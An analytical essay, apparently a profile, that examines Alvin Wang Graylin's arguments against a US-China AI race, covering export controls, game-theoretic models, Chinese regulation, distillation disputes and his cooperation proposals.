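Graylin had formed most of his position on China by early 2024. He told Bye that companies and countries were developing AI too fast because they were racing one another. He thought that if any one of them won, everybody else would lose, because the winner would be too tempted to use AI for its own gain. He wanted researchers from China, the United States, Britain, India and elsewhere to pool their computing power, build a single AGI and share it with everyone. He called this an Apollo project, as opposed to a Manhattan Project, which makes bombs. Apollo was an odd model for ending a race, since the United States ran it to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. Graylin admitted that his plan sounded "totally idealistic".

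He hoped policymakers would read the book. The day after the e-book came out, George Washington University hosted an online talk about it. *Book Talk* (Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub, 2024) advertised the event as a chance to hear the authors' hopes, concerns and ideas. He reached a wider audience with an article he wrote with Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy. MIT Technology Review published it on January 21, 2025, a day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1.

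In *There Can Be No Winners in a US-China AI Arms Race*, Graylin and Triolo (2025) argued that American confidence rested on a lead in advanced chips and on the belief that more computing power would keep producing better models. Chinese developers, however, were by then getting nearly the same results with far less computing power. In their view, the greater danger came from criminals and rogue groups who might use advanced AI as a weapon, and both countries had an interest in stopping them. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, Graylin and Triolo present cooperation on AI safety as a strategic necessity rather than a concession.

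Graylin's views on the race and on misuse had changed since the book. In 2024 he had mainly warned about what the winner of a race would do, but in the article he and Triolo also doubted that the United States could win one. They called misuse the real existential threat, although Graylin had told Bye that it would not threaten humanity's survival. DeepSeek's success was good evidence that the gap between the two countries had narrowed, but weaker evidence that chips no longer mattered, since a company with equally efficient methods and more chips could still pull ahead.

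The business site PYMNTS ran a summary of the article on February 6. A month later, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), published in Lawfare, reached a conclusion similar to Graylin and Triolo's. But it also described something of a panic in the United States, with many people calling on the government to make sure that America won the race.

### Fellowships, teaching and the TED talk

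On April 21, 2025, Graylin gave a seminar on the US-China AI race at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab. By June, when he joined Rosenberg and Bye for Voices of VR's *Socratic debate on future of AI XR from AWE 2025 panel*, he had left HTC and was at Stanford. He is a digital fellow at the lab and wrote an essay on US-China policy for the essay collection the Digitalist Papers. The lab is part of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, as AWE's speaker page shows, so the biographies that place him at the institute refer to the same post. Stanford lists no set duties or hours for him.

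Lawfare calls Graylin a senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, but his full title, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, is "Non-Resident Honorary Senior Fellow on Technology". Non-resident means that he is not based at the centre, and honorary posts are usually unpaid. The centre also uses "honorary" in the byline of his later essay, *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

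He also teaches. Stanford and the Chicago Council list him as a lecturer at MIT, and Lawfare lists him as a professor of AI and technology policy at the University of Washington. Braver Angels, an American group that tries to reduce political polarisation and has him on its advisory council, lists both positions. None of them names a course or department or gives a start date. He has so many other commitments that he probably does not hold a full-time professorship at the University of Washington, but this is not clear from the biographies. ByteCast's host introduced him as a distinguished professor at Beihang University in Beijing, a title that these later biographies omit.

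By February 2024, Graylin was on the science and ethics council of the Virtual World Society, Furness's nonprofit, advising on the responsible use of new technology. He became chairman later that year. Several biographies say he also advises governments and large companies, but do not name any.

In December 2025 NPR still listed Graylin as a vice-chair of IVRA, a VR industry alliance that a Chinese ministry helped to set up. People who hear him call for cooperation with China should know about this post, though it does not make his arguments wrong. His Stanford and Lawfare biographies do not mention it.

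The NPR biography accompanied a radio version of his argument. In November 2025, he had given a ten-minute TED talk at the TEDNext conference with Manoush Zomorodi, the host of NPR's TED Radio Hour, according to Academic English UK's *3 possible futures for AI* (2026), a listening exercise based on the talk. The radio segment followed on December 19. In *A tech strategist's take on why the U.S. and China should work …*, Zomorodi and Monteleone (2025) summarised his message that AI will bring either humanity's demise or an era of abundance, and that the two countries must stop racing and start collaborating to avoid disaster. They introduced him as a "tech strategist" and listed his work at Intel, IBM, Trend Micro and WatchGuard, but did not mention HTC.

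## What does Graylin now argue about the AI race, and how strong are the arguments?

Graylin now argues that the United States is in an AI race that no country can win for long, and that China is mostly pursuing different goals. He makes this case mainly in two essays and an interview. "Beyond Rivalry", written for the Digitalist Papers, appeared by December 2025. *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, written for the Asia Society, dates from spring 2026, since it uses figures for April. He gave the interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, that summer, after the May summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

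His case has five premises. AI has no finish line, so no country can gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large and lasting enough to dominate all rivals. Denying China chips cannot preserve the American lead. Models are becoming cheap and interchangeable. China cares less about AGI than about diffusion, the spread of good-enough AI through its economy. And China already regulates AI, so the United States could do the same without falling behind.

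### Can anyone win?

Graylin disputes the usual account of how one lab could win the AI race. In that account, the lab builds AGI and sets it to work on AI research. Each system then builds a better successor, faster every time, until the lab has a superintelligence that rivals cannot match. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that intelligence is not the same as knowledge. He argued that a system with an IQ of a million that had seen only game shows would know little about the world, and that discoveries require experiments, which take time.

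That answer is good for medicine, where trials take years, but weaker for AI research, which is largely writing code and testing it on computers. Faster research would also make a short lead more valuable. If AI sped up research tenfold, a three-month lead would amount to thirty months of progress at the old rate. Graylin points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, but four years would be an enormous lead in AI.

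Graylin's best evidence is that recent leads have been short. In the spring essay, he put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12–14 months. By August, Shao and Graylin (2026) wrote in *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs China* that open models might be "no more than a few months behind". The best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind in December.

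These comparisons mostly leave out unreleased models, such as the Mythos model that Anthropic initially kept from the public. Graylin also says Chinese models score within 2 or 3% of American ones on benchmarks. Near the top of a scale, that can be a large difference, since a model that scores 94% makes twice as many mistakes as one that scores 97%. In *Virtual Fireside*, an exchange of questions with Shao from August, Graylin cited government tests in which the strongest Chinese open model scored about half as high as the leading American model on cyberattack skills. He cited them to argue that open models are not especially dangerous, but they also suggest the gap is wider in a field with direct military uses.

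Graylin also doubts that armed forces could use a short lead. Approving a model for classified American work can take more than a year, and planners of recent operations against Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old. A lead of weeks would disappear before the military could use it, unless the United States were willing to launch an all-out attack with an untested system. This is a strong practical point, although a government that believed it had a decisive lead could shorten the approval process.

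These doubts are compatible with Graylin's 2024 warning about what a winner would do, provided that even a brief lead is dangerous. A government that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to use it quickly, and a rival that fears this has a reason to strike first. But Graylin also argues that fear of retaliation would restrain both governments, as it has with nuclear weapons. If he is right, a winner would be much less dangerous than he said in 2024. He now worries more about hackers and terrorists, mass job losses and a crash in AI investment.

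### The Stag Hunt

Graylin thinks American policymakers treat AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, even though both would do better by cooperating. He prefers the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together and each eat for a month, or each can catch a hare alone and eat for a week. Anyone who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. One hunter's reward, in weeks of food, is:

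| | The other hunts the stag | The other hunts hares |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt the stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hares | 1 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that the other hunter joins in, hunting the stag brings 4*p* weeks of food on average, while a hare always brings 1, so the stag is the better choice when *p* is above 1 in 4. Both hunting the stag and both hunting hares are stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, because neither hunter gains by changing course alone. Talking beforehand helps, because a hunter who plans to catch a hare gains nothing by lying about it.

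In Graylin's version of the stag hunt, the stag is superintelligence and the hares are applications such as AI in factories and hospitals. He says the United States is chasing the stag alone while China collects hares. He recommends that both countries work on such applications first and pursue superintelligence together later, once they understand the risks better.

But one country might well build superintelligence by itself, whereas a lone hunter cannot catch this stag. A country that wanted dominance would also not want to share. Suppose a country gets *w* weeks of food, instead of 1, if it races while the other cooperates. Cooperating then brings 4*p*, and racing brings *wp* + (1 − *p*), so cooperation pays only when *p* is above 1/(5 − *w*). If *w* is 3, *p* must be above one half. If *w* is 4, no value of *p* is high enough, and above 4 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Promises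 to cooperate are also less reliable, because a country could gain by making one and then racing.

The Stag Hunt works only if racing alone brings little, which is what Graylin needs to prove, so it is not a separate argument against a decisive advantage. He accepts that military competition is a prisoner's dilemma and applies the Stag Hunt to the rest of the AI race. But the two are hard to separate when armed forces use versions of the same models that companies sell to the public.

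He also calls tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, the "mathematically optimal" strategy when a game repeats. That is wrong as a general claim. Tit-for-tat did well in computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but the best strategy depends on the opponent. Constant betrayal, for example, earns more against someone who always cooperates. Two tit-for-tat players can also get stuck retaliating against each other after a single misread move.

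Cooperation also depends on the size of the prize, *w*. If *w* is 5, tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation as long as the chance of another round is at least 1 in 4. If *w* is 9, it fails, because a player who betrays in one round and cooperates in the next earns 9 and then 0, an average of 4.5, while steady cooperation earns 4 per round.

There may also be no next round, because if the first country to reach superintelligence can dominate the others, nobody can punish it afterwards. Abraham, Kavner, Moon and Matheny modelled this problem in the same volume as "Beyond Rivalry". According to Greenwood's AI-written summary of *The Digitalist Papers* (2025), they found that cooperation is stable when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the benefits of waiting are large, but fragile when AGI is expected soon or the first mover's advantage looks large. This is a problem for Graylin, who forecasts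 that AGI is near.

### Chips and copying

Graylin draws most directly on his years in China when he discusses export controls. He was working there when the United States imposed restrictions on Huawei and chipmaking machines. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the Chinese government called his friends in the chip industry the next day to offer money and help finding customers. Officials later made data centres buy some domestic chips, so companies whose products were three to five years behind got their first real customers. This is useful testimony about how the government reacted, but it cannot show how good Chinese chips would be today without the controls.

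He relies on public examples for the controls' effect on AI models, including a Chinese food-delivery company that trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on 50,000 Huawei chips. In spring he called the attempt to stop China developing frontier AI "both unenforceable and counterproductive". But after visiting the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, he gave a more mixed account in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written with Triolo and colleagues. Chinese engineers told him that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. Training the most advanced models still relied largely on Nvidia-class hardware outside China. He concluded that the controls "impose measurable costs" but that tightening them further would bring smaller returns.

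Defenders of the controls can accept much of this, since they wanted a two-generation gap. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the policy, names Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as a leading believer in technological choke points. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, urged a House committee in April to rigorously enforce the ban on selling advanced chips to China, according to Rosen's *Our AI Race with China* (2026). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, called chip smuggling "a pervasive threat", Rosen reported in *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (2026).

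In December, *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) put the value of restricted Nvidia chips that had reached China at $10 billion. That supports Graylin's view that chips are getting past the controls. It also suggests that Chinese buyers want them badly. The US Commerce Department has now issued a rule on remote access to American technology.

In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities. This supports Graylin's case. He had told the Council on Foreign Relations much the same, and algorithms, unlike chips, spread through papers and job changes. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, presumably because researchers need it to find and test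 new algorithms. That weakens Graylin's case, because Chinese labs with fewer chips might follow closely but struggle to take the lead.

How Chinese developers follow American ones is in dispute. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In November, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that an unnamed US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

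Graylin had already answered the general charge of copying in spring. He said that most or all labs distil one another's models, and that researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers. A Carnegie China study found that more elite AI researchers now work in China than in the United States (covered in Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). This makes it implausible that Chinese labs only copy, though they may still copy some work.

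If the US official is right, Graylin's claim that leads are hard to keep becomes stronger, because a company that sells access to its model is also helping rivals catch up. But Chinese labs would then depend on American models, and cutting off their access could widen the gap again. Just Security argues for government action partly because the copied capabilities could reach the Chinese armed forces.

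### Do cheap models rule out an advantage?

In *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (Graylin, 2026), a June essay, Graylin argued that the first lab to build AGI will not collect the wages of the workers it replaces, because rivals will soon offer something similar, prices will fall and the gains will go to customers. He compared the labs to Cisco, which sold equipment for the internet and was right about the internet's importance. Cisco's shares still lost at least 86% of their value after the dot-com bubble burst and did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025.

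He estimated in spring that new Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as leading American ones. By July, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. CNAS's *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) also reported rapid growth in Chinese models' share of global AI workloads, from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later, but treated it as a danger.

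OpenRouter users can easily switch to a cheaper model, so they may not be typical. Graylin himself reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $44 billion in May 2026, about 40 times its level at the start of 2025. Customers who pay several times more for an American model evidently don't consider the Chinese one a full substitute. He attributed much of the growth to a "frenzy" over AI agents and predicted, perhaps rightly, that it would fade. Low profits would not rule out a strategic advantage in any case, because a government could gain military power from a company that loses money.

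### Is China racing?

Graylin's best evidence that China has priorities other than reaching AGI as fast as possible is its response to Nvidia's H200 chip. A government with that goal would have welcomed the chip, which Graylin thinks performs about twice as well as Huawei's. But when the United States allowed sales to China, the Chinese government required its companies to get approval before buying. By spring, remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that none had been sold.

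The refusal shows that the Chinese government was willing to give up some speed for independence, which also makes sense as preparation for a longer race. The refusal weakens Graylin's argument against export controls, because China is building its own chips even when Americans offer better ones. Looser controls might not slow that effort. He could reply that earlier controls created the fear behind it. He thinks Chinese policy comes from insecurity, which American officials mistake for ambition, and that the right response is reassurance.

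*The AGI Windfall Mirage* says that China's "AI Plus" plan, a government programme to spread the use of AI, aims for 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Graylin gave later dates in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, where he also said that perhaps one or two Chinese labs pursue AGI with an American mindset. By contrast, Grace Shao, who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, said in *Virtual Fireside* that the founders of Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are all very serious about AGI, and that Alibaba talks publicly about superintelligence. Graylin reported from Shanghai that Chinese labs see AGI as one long-term goal among several and define it as AI "smart enough to do human work". But AI that can do human work could also do AI research, which is why people fear a runaway lead.

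Graylin goes too far when he says that China has no race narrative "at all". Zhou's *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (July 2026) reported an academic's warning that China could not risk losing. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* takes the middle position that Chinese developers are racing on other measures of progress, partly because of government policy and partly because of industry constraints. If a chip shortage is keeping them from the frontier, they might race harder with more chips.

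### What do China's rules cover?

American AI executives often say that they cannot slow down because China won't. Graylin calls this "complete BS" and says it serves the companies' commercial interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* supports his account of the lobbying, which has included newspaper ads and industry white papers. But companies could profit from the claim even if it were true, so their motives don't show that it is false.

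The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes China's AI regulations as the most extensive and detailed in the world, and says they did not dramatically slow innovation. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that China's internet regulator had checked 700 or 800 models before release. He also listed rules on AI content labels, addictive products and chatbots that act as virtual girlfriends or boyfriends.

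He concludes from this that the United States could regulate AI without losing much speed, and that China is not racing, because "a country racing for supremacy doesn't brake its own runners". These conclusions are in tension. If the rules barely slow Chinese labs, they are not much of a brake, and they are little evidence of whether China would give up speed for safety.

Graylin acknowledged after his Shanghai visit that Chinese regulators focus on whether AI content obeys state rules and avoids politically sensitive topics. They pay much less attention to catastrophic misuse or to systems that escape human control. According to a Lawfare article, China's model registration likewise governs content standards and information. China's experience therefore can't show how much strict tests for catastrophic risks would burden American labs.

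This may be changing. Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" in a 2026 speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Triolo, who also attended the Shanghai conference, saw a growing network of Chinese safety researchers and evaluators. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the most technically capable of them, has no known legal power to inspect companies' models before release.

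### The proposals

Graylin first proposes narrowing export controls to military threats and weapons of mass destruction. This is hard to do with chips, because the same chip can run a chatbot or a weapons programme. Chip controls, whether broad or narrow, are also a poor defence against some biological and chemical threats. He points out that AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein structures, has only 93 million parameters and runs on a laptop. In 2022 researchers used a drug-discovery model of similar size to generate 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours on a desktop computer.

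He suggests that a better safeguard would apply when the molecules are made. He says China and the United States produce nearly all the machines that do this and could program them to reject dangerous orders. This is one of his most convincing ideas because it addresses a specific risk, needs both countries to act and doesn't depend on which one is ahead.

He also expects the United States to benefit from openly published Chinese models, but that benefit could shrink. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, though it exempted those already public through open-source releases, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

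His second proposal is to replace the arms race with an "innovation race" in fields such as healthcare and education. He compares this to the Space Race, which he credits with GPS, Teflon and the precursor of the internet. These are poor examples because the US military developed GPS and funded the internet's precursor, and a DuPont chemist discovered Teflon in 1938, before the Space Race. Governments can still spend more on healthcare and education, but these examples give little reason to think that a peaceful race produces the most useful inventions.

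The third is to hold talks on safety. Graylin wants emergency hotlines, so that neither government mistakes a terrorist's cyberattack for the other's, and a way to warn each other about security holes in banks and power grids. He used to expect trade to keep relations stable, but changed his mind because both countries accepted the cost of cutting ties. He now prefers arrangements that rest on shared dangers and do not require trust.

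ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* sets out the main objections. The only round of official AI talks in 2024 achieved little, agreements would be hard to verify, and critics expect China to use the talks to complain about export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls off the agenda and limit the talks to technical problems. Graylin would go further and remove a few Chinese companies from US restriction lists as a trial. He accepts that sceptics are right about China's motives but thinks a deal is worthwhile if it improves on the present situation. He cites as a precedent a 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, made by adversaries who expected to remain so. His standard is sensible for hotlines, which help both sides even if neither is sincere. Removing companies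 from the lists is riskier, because they could gain technology that the United States cannot take back.

Graylin still wants a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. axrlab's *The dark forest of AI cooperation* objects that CERN was possible because it made nothing that a country could immediately use for its own benefit. An article in Lawfare also proposes a joint US-China lab, but for the opposite reason to Graylin's. It assumes that advanced AI could guarantee dominance, and argues that both countries should therefore get it at the same time. That is a stronger reason for such a drastic step, because if leads are as short-lived as Graylin says, neither government has much to fear from the other's lab. Graylin also argues that about a hundred labs are duplicating one another's work and that pooling it could cut demand for chips and energy a hundredfold. But in *Virtual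 Fireside* he said that companies justify their data centres mainly by the computing they expect to need to run models, and a shared training project would not remove that demand.
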